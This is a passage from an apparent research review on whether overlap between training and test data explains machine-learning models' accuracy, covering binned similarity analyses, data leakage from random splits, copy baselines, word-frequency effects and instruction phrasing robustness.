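| Below 0.25 | 11% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 18% | 86% | 23% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 25% | 77% | 22% |

F1 tends to rise with the share of positives even if the model gets no better at telling the classes apart. In *All-paths graph kernel for protein-protein interaction extraction*, Airola, Pyysalo and colleagues (2008) illustrated this with a system that labels every pair of proteins as interacting. It got an F-score of 30 on a dataset where 17% of the pairs interact, and 70 on one where half of them do.

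The growing share of relevant abstracts is more than enough to explain the rise in F1 on BC3ACT. If the model's hit rate and false alarm rate had stayed the same as in the lowest interval, that growth alone would have raised F1 from 56 to about 68 in the second interval and 73 in the third. F1 reached only 59.9 and 63.0, so its rise is not evidence that familiar wording helped the model.

By the same calculation, though, the changing mix of abstracts would have lowered accuracy by less than one point. Most of the fall comes from false alarms, which rose from 14% to 23% of irrelevant abstracts between the first two intervals. Perhaps the irrelevant abstracts that most resemble the training data share the vocabulary of protein research, and a model whose training set was half relevant treats that vocabulary as a sign of relevance.

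### Twenty sentences from film reviews

On SST-2, accuracy seems to jump from 85.0% to 93.4% once similarity passes 0.25. Elangovan and colleagues gave the size of the lowest interval only as 1.1% of the test set, so the number of sentences in it has to be inferred. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) puts the test set at 1,821 sentences, which would leave about 20 in this interval. An accuracy of 85.0% would then mean 17 correct answers. The interval's other scores, a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, fit this count if the model called five sentences positive, was right about three of them and missed one other positive sentence.

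The 95% Wilson interval for 17 correct out of 20 is 0.64 to 0.95, which includes the model's overall accuracy of 0.932. A model with that accuracy would make at least three errors in a random sample of 20 sentences about 15% of the time. The estimate for the top overlap interval is not much more certain. The model got two of its roughly 63 sentences wrong, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.89 to 0.99.

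More than 95% of the sentences are in the two middle intervals, and accuracy is slightly lower in the one with higher similarity. When the sentences are divided into quarters by similarity, accuracy varies by only 1.3 points and is almost the same in the lowest and highest quarters. Each quarter has about 455 sentences, so the standard error of a difference between two quarters is 1.7 points, and the data show no clear relation between word overlap and accuracy. One reason may be that sentences with similar wording can express opposite sentiments.

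Elangovan and colleagues found a steadier rise on SST-2 when they counted pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. Accuracy went from 92.3 to 94.8, 95.4 and 100.0 across the four intervals. The 100.0 is based on seven or eight sentences, and the first increase, between the two largest groups, is barely larger than chance would easily produce.

### Changing the split instead of the bins

A binned analysis compares one model's scores on different test items, and the items in one bin may be harder than those in another. Elangovan and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with AIMed, the dataset of relations between proteins. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set while the model trains on the rest. They did this once with a random split and once with all examples from a document kept in the same fold. Both runs test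 the same items, but with different training data.

| | Random split | Documents kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, single words | 97 | 67 |
| Mean similarity, three-word runs | 73 | 21 |
| F1 of BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT | 77.9 | 64.4 |
| F1 of a recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 71.7 | 58.7 |
| F1 of a convolutional network | 69.9 | 56.1 |

The drop is large and almost the same for three different models. Researchers in the field already knew that the choice of split mattered. Airola and colleagues cite a finding by Sætre and others that random splitting could inflate F-scores on AIMed by up to 18 points. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Kernel Methods to Extract Protein–Protein Interactions from Literature* rejects random splitting as a clear case of information leakage, and notes that the problem is worse here than in many other fields because sentences about protein interactions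 often name more than two proteins.

The 13-point difference in F1 cannot be attributed entirely to the 30-point difference in similarity, because the new split changes more than the overlap. Airola and colleagues describe a sentence that begins "P1 and P2" and then states something about P3. Whatever it states about P1 and P3 is almost certainly true of P2 and P3 as well. If one pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can get the test pair right by repeating the answer to the training pair. Keeping each document entirely in either the training set or the test set removes that answer from the training data along with the shared wording. It also removes the other sentences from the test documents, which share their subject and phrasing, so the model is tested on papers it has seen no part of.

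The make-up of the test folds can change too. Some documents report many interactions and others few, and F1 is sensitive to the difference. When Airola and colleagues ran their own system on AIMed with each document kept in a single fold, its F-score averaged 56.4, with a standard deviation of 5 points across the ten folds. Other details of the set-up also affect scores. When Elangovan and colleagues reran the two older networks, the scores were 5 and 8 points below the developers' published figures, even with random splits.

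Word overlap also measures this kind of leakage poorly. Elangovan and colleagues replaced the names of the two proteins being asked about with "PROTEIN1" and "PROTEIN2" and all other protein names with "PROTEIN". Two examples from one sentence can then contain exactly the same words and score 100, even though they concern different protein pairs and may have different answers. The placeholders also occur in almost every example, so they probably account for part of the score of 67 that remains after the documents are separated.

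### What later studies found

Exact duplicates between training and test sets have inflated the scores of models that write code. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, tested eight pretrained models on tasks such as repairing code and translating it between programming languages. Some benchmarks had the same items in both sets, which raised the models' scores, and some test sets repeated items, which distorted the results further. In tasks that turn one piece of code into another, much of the output was an exact copy of the input, and this copying is unrelated to the training examples.

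*An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) compares pretraining data with test questions in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa were between 3% and 10% more accurate on questions that shared wording with the pretraining text than on the test sets as a whole. Some questions appeared in that text word for word, often in articles about the test itself.

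Overlap can have a much larger effect when the test items are very short. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) re-examines neural networks that learned artificial languages from as few as ten example strings. In one language, nearly 96% of a million test samples were either "a" or "aa", both of which were in the training set. Another had 13,717 different test strings, only six of which were in the training set. The networks appeared to generalise well on languages of the first kind and poorly on those of the second, even though the first language is formally more complex. These results concern overlap between whole strings, so they show how much exact repetition can inflate a score but are weaker evidence about partial matches.

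Researchers can also reword a test item and see whether the score falls. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) examines Bloomz, a language model whose training data contained a standard translation test. The researchers replaced the test's source sentences with versions another model had translated from a third language, then had Bloomz translate these into Tamil. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared runs of words, to measure both how closely the new sources matched the originals and how good the Tamil was. The Tamil scored above 60 when the new source scored between 20 and 50, but between 45 and 50 when the source scored between 10 and 20. Some of that drop must come from errors in the reworded sentences, since a poor translation loses meaning as well as wording.

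Other results are less favourable to overlap as a predictor. Islam and Surdeanu sorted test prompts for their safety filter into ten overlap bins but did not report a score for each bin. Their results still allow a rough comparison between training sets. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, their largest filter had an F1 of 78.7 after training on AEGIS2.0 and 63.8 after training on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. AEGIS2.0 also overlapped more with those test prompts. On the ToxicChat test prompts, the filter scored 71.2 after training on AEGIS2.0 and 63.6 after training on WildGuardMix, although both training sets overlapped with the test prompts to almost the same degree. Something other than shared words, perhaps the rules for labelling a prompt unsafe, caused this gap of nearly eight points.

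Removing the training examples closest to the test problems doesn't always hurt accuracy more than removing examples at random. In *To See is Not to Master* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to write code with private software libraries, then repeated the training without the most similar examples. The models scored nearly the same as they did after random removal. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings instead of shared tokens, so the result is only indirect evidence about token overlap.

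Elangovan and colleagues argued that a high test score could reflect similarity between the test and training sets, and so measure memorisation instead of generalisation. Their binned results support the weaker claim that small fine-tuned models often do better on test items that share more words with the training data. The association was clearest when the task was to find names in text. On film reviews it nearly disappeared when the groups were of equal size, and on protein abstracts it was positive or negative depending on the metric.

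## Does higher accuracy on familiar prompts mean that the model copies?

Small fine-tuned models often do better on test items that resemble their training data, as the binned results of Elangovan and colleagues show. The models may be copying answers from similar training examples, or the familiar items may be easier for some other reason. To narrow down the explanations, researchers can calculate the score that copying alone would get and look at test items whose nearest training example has a different answer.

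### Repeated questions in trivia datasets

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, searched three collections of factual questions for repeats. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from web searches, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. Many test questions are reworded versions of training questions with the same answer, though none of the three collections has exact duplicate questions.

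| Dataset | Test questions that reword a training question | Test questions whose answer also occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

The figures for reworded questions come from human annotators, who took 1,000 questions from each test set and compared each with up to 50 training questions that had a similar answer. In a sample of 100 repeats, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" shares seven of its eight tokens with the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Other repeats would be easy to miss by counting tokens. "Who has scored more goals in the premier league" shares only four of its nine tokens with "most goals scored by a premier league player", so a binned analysis would put it in a middle bin.

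Lewis and colleagues then compared several question-answering systems with two copy baselines, or copiers. Each copier finds the training question most similar to the test question and repeats its answer. One used TF-IDF, a word-matching method that gives rare words more weight, and the other used embeddings from a trained search system. In the table below, FID and DPR are "open-book" systems, which look up Wikipedia passages before answering. T5-11B and BART are "closed-book" models, which answer only from what they learned in training. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

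| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Embedding copier | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| TF-IDF copier | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

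The TF-IDF copier had no training, yet it correctly answered 22.2% of Natural Questions, 23.5% of TriviaQA and 19.4% of WebQuestions. It scores zero in the last column because it can only repeat answers from the training set.

BART's scores are close to those of the embedding copier in every column. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set and BART got 67.6% of them right, so they contributed about 22 of its 26.5 points. Copying is a good explanation of BART's performance on this dataset.

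FID's accuracy also falls steeply, from 71.3% on repeated questions to 34.5% on new questions with new answers, so a plot of accuracy against familiarity would slope upwards for both models. But copying gets none of the new questions with new answers right, and in the group where the better copier gets 7.0%, FID gets 48.3%. FID may well have copied some answers to repeated questions, but the slope can't show how many, because a system that finds the right passage would also get many of those questions right.

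A closed-book model cannot work out from a general rule who voiced a character in a film, so it must have seen the fact in training. T5-11B's score of 9.4% on new questions with new answers therefore shows how many of these facts it had retained from pretraining, and is little evidence of whether it could apply a skill to a new case.

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tested T5-11B on questions that combine familiar elements in a new way. Of the model's answers, 63.2% also occurred in the training data. Some overlap is expected, because many of the correct answers occur there too. In a separate study, Lewis and colleagues put that share at about 46% for questions that don't repeat a training question. The comparison is rough because the two studies grouped questions differently. It suggests that T5-11B reused training answers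 more often than it should have, but by a smaller margin than 63.2% alone implies.

Lewis and colleagues counted a question as repeated only if the training question had the same answer, so copying that answer is always correct for their repeated questions. Copying gives a wrong answer when the closest training example has a different answer, as with the questions about the capitals of France and Spain.

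### How well copying works on other tasks

In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) ran a copy baseline on eight classification tasks. They used sentence embeddings instead of token counts to find each test item's nearest training example, so their results concern token overlap only indirectly. The average single-word overlap between test items and their nearest examples varied widely. It was 0.13 for a set of tweets, 0.34 for MNLI and 0.95 for ANLI.

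In MNLI and ANLI, the model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. The ANLI statements are harder because people wrote them to fool earlier models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fine-tuned model is RoBERTa-large, which has 354 million parameters.

| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Copying the nearest label | Fine-tuned model |
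|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | choose which person a sentence refers to | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.3 |
| ANLI | passage and statement, adversarial | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.3 |
| MNLI | passage and statement | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.9 |
| MRPC | decide whether two sentences mean the same | 56.5 | 62.7 | 88.6 |
| TweetEval | positive or negative tweet | 45.5 | 81.1 | 94.5 |
| SST-2 | positive or negative film review sentence | 48.9 | 78.9 | 96.5 |
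| AG News | topic of a news article | 25.7 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| IMDb | positive or negative film review | 50.2 | 72.8 | 95.1 |

Copying is barely better than guessing on WinoGrande and ANLI, so it can't explain the model's scores there. On AG News it comes within six points of the model, but that doesn't mean that the model copies. Articles about sport resemble each other, so a model can get the topic right either by copying or by learning which words indicate sport. When the copy baseline is high, we can't tell from accuracy on that test set which of the two a model is doing.

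Copying labels works even when the training and test items come from different collections. When Kambhatla and colleagues gave each IMDb review the label of the nearest SST-2 sentence, they got 69.9% right. Both collections are about films, but SST-2 consists of single sentences rather than whole reviews, so few of the pairs can have been near-copies.

The result also depends on the embeddings. When Kambhatla and colleagues took them from the fine-tuned model, copying the answer of the nearest training example scored 89.1% on MNLI, less than a point below the model. The nearest examples now shared only 12% of their words with the test items on average. Fine-tuning had taught the model to place items with the same answer close together, so the search for the nearest example already used what the model had learned about the task. A copy baseline therefore needs a similarity measure that has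 not been trained on the task.

Some researchers compare predictions item by item instead of comparing scores. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) does this for GPT-4o-mini, with labelled examples supplied in the prompt rather than as training data. For 49% of AG News items, all ten selected examples had the same label, and on those items the model agreed with a vote of the nearest examples 99.4% of the time. But if an article is plainly about sport, a model that ignores the examples will agree with the vote too, so items on which the nearest examples are wrong are more informative.

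### When the nearest example has a different label

Kambhatla and colleagues therefore split the items into two groups by whether the nearest training example has the same correct answer (a label match). They then ranked the items in each group by their average similarity to the five nearest training examples. The table compares the model's accuracy on the least similar 30% and the most similar 30% of each group.

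| Dataset | Different label, least similar | Different label, most similar | Same label, least similar | Same label, most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.2 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| ANLI | 60.3 | 49.2 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| MNLI | 89.4 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| MRPC | 84.5 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 92.8 |
| TweetEval | 81.9 | 83.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
| SST-2 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| AG News | 73.2 | 65.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
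| IMDb | 86.8 | 92.3 | 95.7 | 97.9 |

Accuracy is higher for the more similar items on all eight datasets when the labels match, but lower on five of the eight when they differ. The clearest case is ANLI, where accuracy falls from 60.3 to 49.2 when the labels differ. Each of those two groups has about 620 items, so the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 63.5 to 67.2 when the labels match is about as large as its standard error.

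One pair of examples from ANLI suggests how a similar training example could mislead a model. The test item and its nearest training example contain the same passage about the Toffee Crisp chocolate bar. The test statement claims that the bar is not sold in the US, while the training statement claims that the company will make a bar with no toffee. Nearly all the words in the two items are the same, but the answer depends on the few that differ. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model over-generalises from the nearest example in such cases.

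A binned analysis that ignored labels would miss this. On MNLI, 54.14% of items have a nearest example with a different label. If that share were the same among the least and most similar items, the pooled accuracy would be

least similar: 0.5414 × 89.40 + 0.4586 × 92.52 = 90.8

most similar: 0.5414 × 86.39 + 0.4586 × 93.26 = 89.5

Similar training examples affect accuracy on MNLI, even though the pooled curve is nearly flat. As similarity increases, accuracy falls by 3.0 points when the labels differ and rises by 0.7 when they match. The rise is too small to be certain of on MNLI alone, but it has the same direction on every other dataset. On ANLI, pooled accuracy falls from 61.4 for the least similar items to 55.6 for the most similar, even though the pattern by label is what one would expect from a model that relies on its nearest training examples.

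The assumption of equal shares matters because close neighbours are usually more likely to have the right label. Suppose that on AG News the labels matched for 80% of the least similar articles and 97% of the most similar. The pooled accuracy would then rise from 93.2% to 97.5%. Almost all of that increase would come from there being fewer articles with mismatched labels, on which the model is less accurate at any similarity, rather than from the model doing better on either kind of article.

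Mismatches can be hard for reasons other than copying. Kambhatla and colleagues inspected 100 of them from five datasets and found that in most, the label of the test item or its neighbour was ambiguous or wrong. In one AG News pair, both articles report that Intel doubled its dividend and expanded its share buyback, but the test article is labelled "business" and the training article "science and technology". A model that answered "science and technology" might be copying or might have made the other defensible choice. Lower accuracy on close mismatches is therefore better evidence of copying if someone has checked the labels.

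### A slope from difficulty alone

Even with perfect labels, accuracy would rise with overlap if easier test prompts had closer matches in the training data. Topic popularity is a likely cause of this pattern. A dataset contains more questions about popular topics, so a test question on one of them is more likely to have a close match. The model has probably also read more about those topics in pretraining, which would make the question easier.

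A hypothetical quiz has 500 questions about football and 500 about botany. The model already knew more about football before fine-tuning. It answers 90% of the football questions and 60% of the botany questions correctly, regardless of how much they overlap with the fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning set has far more questions about football, so the football questions in the quiz tend to share more tokens with their closest fine-tuning examples.

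| Token overlap | Football questions | Botany questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 300 | 45 + 180 = 225 | 64% |
| Middle | 150 | 150 | 135 + 90 = 225 | 75% |
| High | 300 | 50 | 270 + 30 = 300 | 86% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points from the lowest bin to the highest, although the model never copies anything. Removing a test question's nearest neighbour from the tuning set would not change the model's answer. If the researcher plotted the two subjects separately, both lines would be flat, at 90% and 60%. But this requires knowing which property makes some questions easier, and real datasets don't come with a list of such properties.

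Lewis and colleagues noticed that common answers in their data, such as countries and public figures, are less likely to appear in the group whose answers never occur in training. That group may therefore be harder for a model that has learned a good deal but does best on well-known subjects. Kambhatla and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons between datasets. Their tasks built from naturally occurring text had closer neighbours than the artificial ones, but were also easier.

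Some of the open-book models' advantage on repeated questions came from the search step, before the models read any passages. Liu, Lewis and colleagues found that DPR's first 20 search results included a passage containing the right answer for 89.5% of repeated questions but only about 75% of new ones. The search step may have learned from similar questions, or the repeated questions may concern facts that many Wikipedia pages mention.

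Prompt length can also make accuracy rise with overlap, even without a shared template. A short question needs only a couple of shared words to score highly. "Who wrote hamlet" has an overlap of 0.67 (2/3) with "who wrote dracula", which has a different answer. A 20-word TriviaQA question about a British admiral who died in a shipwreck in 1707 scores only 0.65 with its true duplicate in the training set, because the two share 13 tokens. Short questions may also be easier. Liu, Lewis and colleagues found that models did better on questions with fewer descriptive details beyond the main names and verb. If short questions are easier, they would raise accuracy in the high-overlap bins even without a useful match.

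### Frequent words and frequent questions

A prompt made of common words is more likely to overlap with some tuning example, and the model has also seen those words more often in pretraining. Either the overlap or the pretraining exposure could raise accuracy. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of pretraining exposure on arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, and tested models trained on it, the largest of which was GPT-J-6B.

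Razeghi and colleagues asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, after showing it a few solved problems in the prompt. They compared accuracy on problems whose first number was among the 10% most frequent in the Pile with accuracy on those whose first number was among the 10% least frequent, though even these appeared millions of times. With two solved problems in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the frequent numbers than for the infrequent ones. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points.

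Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with 23 and 24. GPT-J-6B's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. But they make no causal claim and allow that other factors may explain part of the gap. Small and round numbers, for example, tend to be both common in text and easy to multiply. This explanation is weaker for 23 and 24, which are almost the same size, although 24 has more small factors. The gap also depends on how difficult the task is. It disappeared when GPT-J-6B converted decades to years, which only means adding a zero, and reached 99.6% accuracy with eight solved examples.

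A direct test of word frequency changes a problem's wording but not its meaning. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in more common and rarer words. They kept 738 pairs that three human annotators all judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 71.5% with the more common wording and 63.6% with the rarer wording, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 88.8% and 80.5%. The arithmetic and answers were identical, so the difference must come from the wording. Word frequency is the obvious explanation, but unusual words can also make a sentence clumsy, and the more common wording may be closer to the original problem, which could have been in the models' training data.

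Rare words reduce accuracy much less in some tasks. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, tested whether language models prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, such as "Victoria finds this book" over "Victoria finds these book". They built 67,000 such pairs from common words and another 67,000 from very rare ones. The typical content word in the rare set was more than 100 times less frequent. The models assigned much lower probabilities to the rare sentences, but their accuracy dropped by only 0.6 to 2.6 points across seven models without instruction tuning. Accuracy fell most on pairs that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. It fell little on agreement between words, which a model can judge from the endings. How much of an overlap curve word frequency can explain therefore depends on what the task requires.

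Some question patterns also appear more often in training than others. Liu, Lewis and colleagues replaced the names in Natural Questions with a placeholder, which turns many questions into patterns such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". FID was more accurate on questions whose pattern was common in training. However, repeated and new questions had a similar mix of common and rare patterns, so pattern frequency could not explain why accuracy was higher on repeated questions.

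They also found that, among questions that combined familiar elements in new ways, the models did worse when the question named an entity that was common in the training questions. Many of these entities were countries. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FID answered 2.2 million, which is the number of farms, instead of 3.2 million. Wikipedia has so much about American agriculture that the search returned several plausible wrong numbers. Someone who only compared accuracy across bins of questions could wrongly conclude that familiar wording doesn't help.

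### Rules are more reliable where there are more data

A model can learn a general rule from its training data and still apply it less accurately to unusual inputs. Fitting a straight line to a set of points is a simple example. The line is a rule with two numbers, a slope and a height, and it can't recall any of the points. With *n* points whose values of *x* have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and with random noise of size σ, the standard error of the line at a new value of *x* is

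σ × √(1/*n* + (*x* − *m*)² ÷ (*n* × *s*²))

For a line fitted to 100 points with noise of standard deviation σ, the line's standard error is 0.10σ at the mean of the data and 0.32σ at three standard deviations from the mean, about three times as large. If predictions within a fixed distance of the true value counted as correct, accuracy would rise with similarity to the training data, even without memorisation.

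Neural networks show a similar pattern. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, divided a network's possible inputs into regions within which the network behaves as a single linear function. Their analysis starts from a standard bound for a fixed model. If a region contains *n* training examples, then with probability of at least 1 − δ the true error rate there exceeds the error rate on those examples by no more than

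√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.43 for ten examples and 0.04 for a thousand. Most test inputs fall in regions with no training examples, so Ji and colleagues extended the bound to also count examples in nearby regions. They then used it to rank test images by how likely the network was to misclassify them. Discarding the images with the highest bounds raised accuracy by up to 20 points. These were image classifiers, and the bound doesn't explain how they reach their answers, but the result shows that the density of training data near an input can predict accuracy without assuming that the network copies nearby examples.

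Language models can also apply a rule more reliably in some cases than in others. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would do better when the correct answer was probable text, even on tasks with a fixed procedure. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested this on o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable. It can hardly have recalled the improbable messages, so it must have had some way of carrying out the procedure. Perhaps knowledge of ordinary text helped it correct its errors in the probable ones.

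People also show similarity effects when they know the rule. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, describe experiments by Hahn and others in which participants learned an explicit rule for classifying drawings. An object belonged to the category if it had an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. Participants then saw 12 examples, three times each, before classifying 96 new drawings. Half of the new drawings resembled the examples in features that the rule didn't mention. Anyone relying on resemblance alone would have got half the drawings wrong, but average error rates were only 5% to 9%. Even so, participants were faster to accept drawings that fit the rule when those drawings also resembled the examples. This is only an analogy, because the participants were human and the effect was on speed, but they were sensitive to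 similarity even while using a rule.

### A case in which overlap explains a good deal

Sometimes a good score depends heavily on repeated material. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) trained a network on many artificial languages in turn to find starting weights that would help it learn a new one. They reported that it could then learn formal patterns from a few examples. Orr Well and colleagues disputed this in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, arguing that much of the apparent generalisation came from overlap between the training and test strings.

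Across 56 languages, Well and colleagues compared the share of test strings that also occurred in training with the network's final test loss, which is higher when the network assigns the test strings lower probability. The correlation was −0.75 after training on ten strings and −0.65 after training on 100, so languages with more overlap tended to have lower loss. Squaring these figures suggests that overlap accounts for 56% and 42% of the variation in loss between languages. They add that the true relationship is probably stronger, because they counted only exact repeats and a network can also reuse parts of strings.

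Differences in difficulty between languages would also produce some of the correlation between overlap and loss, even if the model memorised nothing. A language with few valid strings will have more overlap, because the same strings keep coming up. It will also tend to be easier to predict, even for a learner that knows its grammar perfectly.

Two other results avoid that problem because they concern one language at a time. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after at most 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network overfit. Its loss on the training strings kept falling while its loss on the test strings rose, most clearly in languages with little overlap.

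The second result concerns a language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. McCoy and Griffiths had scored the network on the 25 most frequent strings, many of which usually appear in training. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 a's, the network had a perfect score. Well and colleagues then tested whether it could tell when longer strings should end, and found that it could do so only up to 38 a's. Training on 100,000 strings, the longest with 37 a's, raised the limit to 45, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have no limit.

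The perfect score was therefore misleading about what the network had learned. But after training on only ten strings, the longest with four a's, the network could tell when strings with up to 51 a's should end, so copying whole strings doesn't explain its behaviour.

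## Do instruction-tuned models do better on prompts that resemble their tuning prompts?

Instruction-tuned models tend to do better on the kinds of task that appear in their tuning data, and often on familiar phrasings too, but researchers have seldom measured either effect with token overlap. Developers tune these models on examples of many tasks, each phrased as a request, rather than on a single task such as classifying film reviews. They hope the models will also follow kinds of request that weren't in the tuning data, an ability called zero-shot generalisation.

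When there is only one task, every test prompt asks for the same thing as every tuning example. With many tasks, a test prompt can resemble a tuning example in its wording, its task or both. Suppose a tuning example reads "Is this film review positive or negative? A dull, lifeless sequel."

| Test prompt | What it shares with the tuning example | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? A sharp, funny sequel. | wording and task | 9/11 = 0.82 |
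| Translate this film review into French. A dull, lifeless sequel. | wording | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Did the critic enjoy the movie? A joyless remake. | task | 1/9 = 0.11 |

Learning to judge reviews should help a model with the question about the critic and do little for the translation, but the translation prompt has the higher token overlap. A high-overlap bin can therefore mix prompts that require a skill practised in tuning with prompts that only share tokens with the tuning prompts.

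### The same task in new words

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) tested models on the same questions under different instructions, so question difficulty can't explain a gap in accuracy between the instructions. Some instructions came from the models' own tuning data, and others were new phrasings written by 36 graduate students in the field. The questions came from MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and from 14 tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained or lost with the new phrasings.

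| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench: question answering | BIG-bench: two classes | BIG-bench: several classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

Accuracy fell with new phrasings of the instructions in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The average drop was 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than five. Three large drops make up over half of the total, and the other 17 comparisons average a loss of 2 points. Accuracy also varied far more across the new phrasings. For Flan-T5 11B on BIG-bench question answering, the standard deviation was 1.8 points across familiar instructions and 8.5 across new ones, so some new phrasings probably worked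 as well as the familiar ones.

On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 11B did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. The instructions in the tuning data may have been better written, but that can't explain this result. The wrong instructions did ask for the right form of answer, such as a choice between categories, and the model may have worked out the rest from the question and its options.

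Sun and colleagues also shrank the gap. They put a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt and adjusted them until paraphrased instructions produced nearly the same output as the originals, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On BIG-bench Lite, the gap between familiar and new phrasings fell from 4.7 to 1.3 points for Alpaca 7B and from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 3B. Accuracy on the familiar phrasings barely changed, so at least part of the original gap came from wording. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) suggest one cause. The templates in FLAN, a widely used tuning collection, contain expressions associated with particular tasks, and a model may learn to respond to those expressions even when they are misleading.

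There is weak evidence that Flan-T5 11B loses more accuracy on instructions that are further from those it was tuned on. Sun and colleagues measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest familiar one, using the model's internal activations instead of shared tokens. The average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 on BIG-bench question answering, where it fell by 3.4. The two classification groups were between these in both distance and accuracy loss. However, this pattern is based on only four groups, and the relationship across individual instructions was also weak (p = 0.08).

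The gap did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models with more than 175 billion parameters may be more robust. Including a solved example in the prompt made the models slightly less sensitive to phrasing.

Rewording a prompt does not always lower accuracy. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tuned LLaMA-2 13B on FLAN tasks and tested it on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.2% when they replaced the plain labels "Question" and "Options" with wordier phrases such as "Consider the following inquiry". It fell to 33.6%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt was in Scottish Gaelic. But the untuned model, which had solved examples in its prompt, fell just as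 far, so the drop probably occurred because neither version could read much Gaelic.

### Similar examples earlier in training

Another way to study similarity is to keep the tuning data fixed and change its order. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization during Instruction Tuning*, did this with LLaMA-2 7B and Flan-mini, a collection of 1,825 tasks. They used 1,600 tasks for tuning, with up to 20 examples each, and the other 225 for testing, with up to five examples each.

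They embedded each example together with its answer. For each tuning example, they calculated the cosine distance to every test example, then combined the average distance with the smallest. They tuned one version of the model on the nearest examples first, another on the farthest first, and a third in random order. Test loss (lower is better) fell fastest with the nearest examples first, and the farthest-first order did worse than random order.

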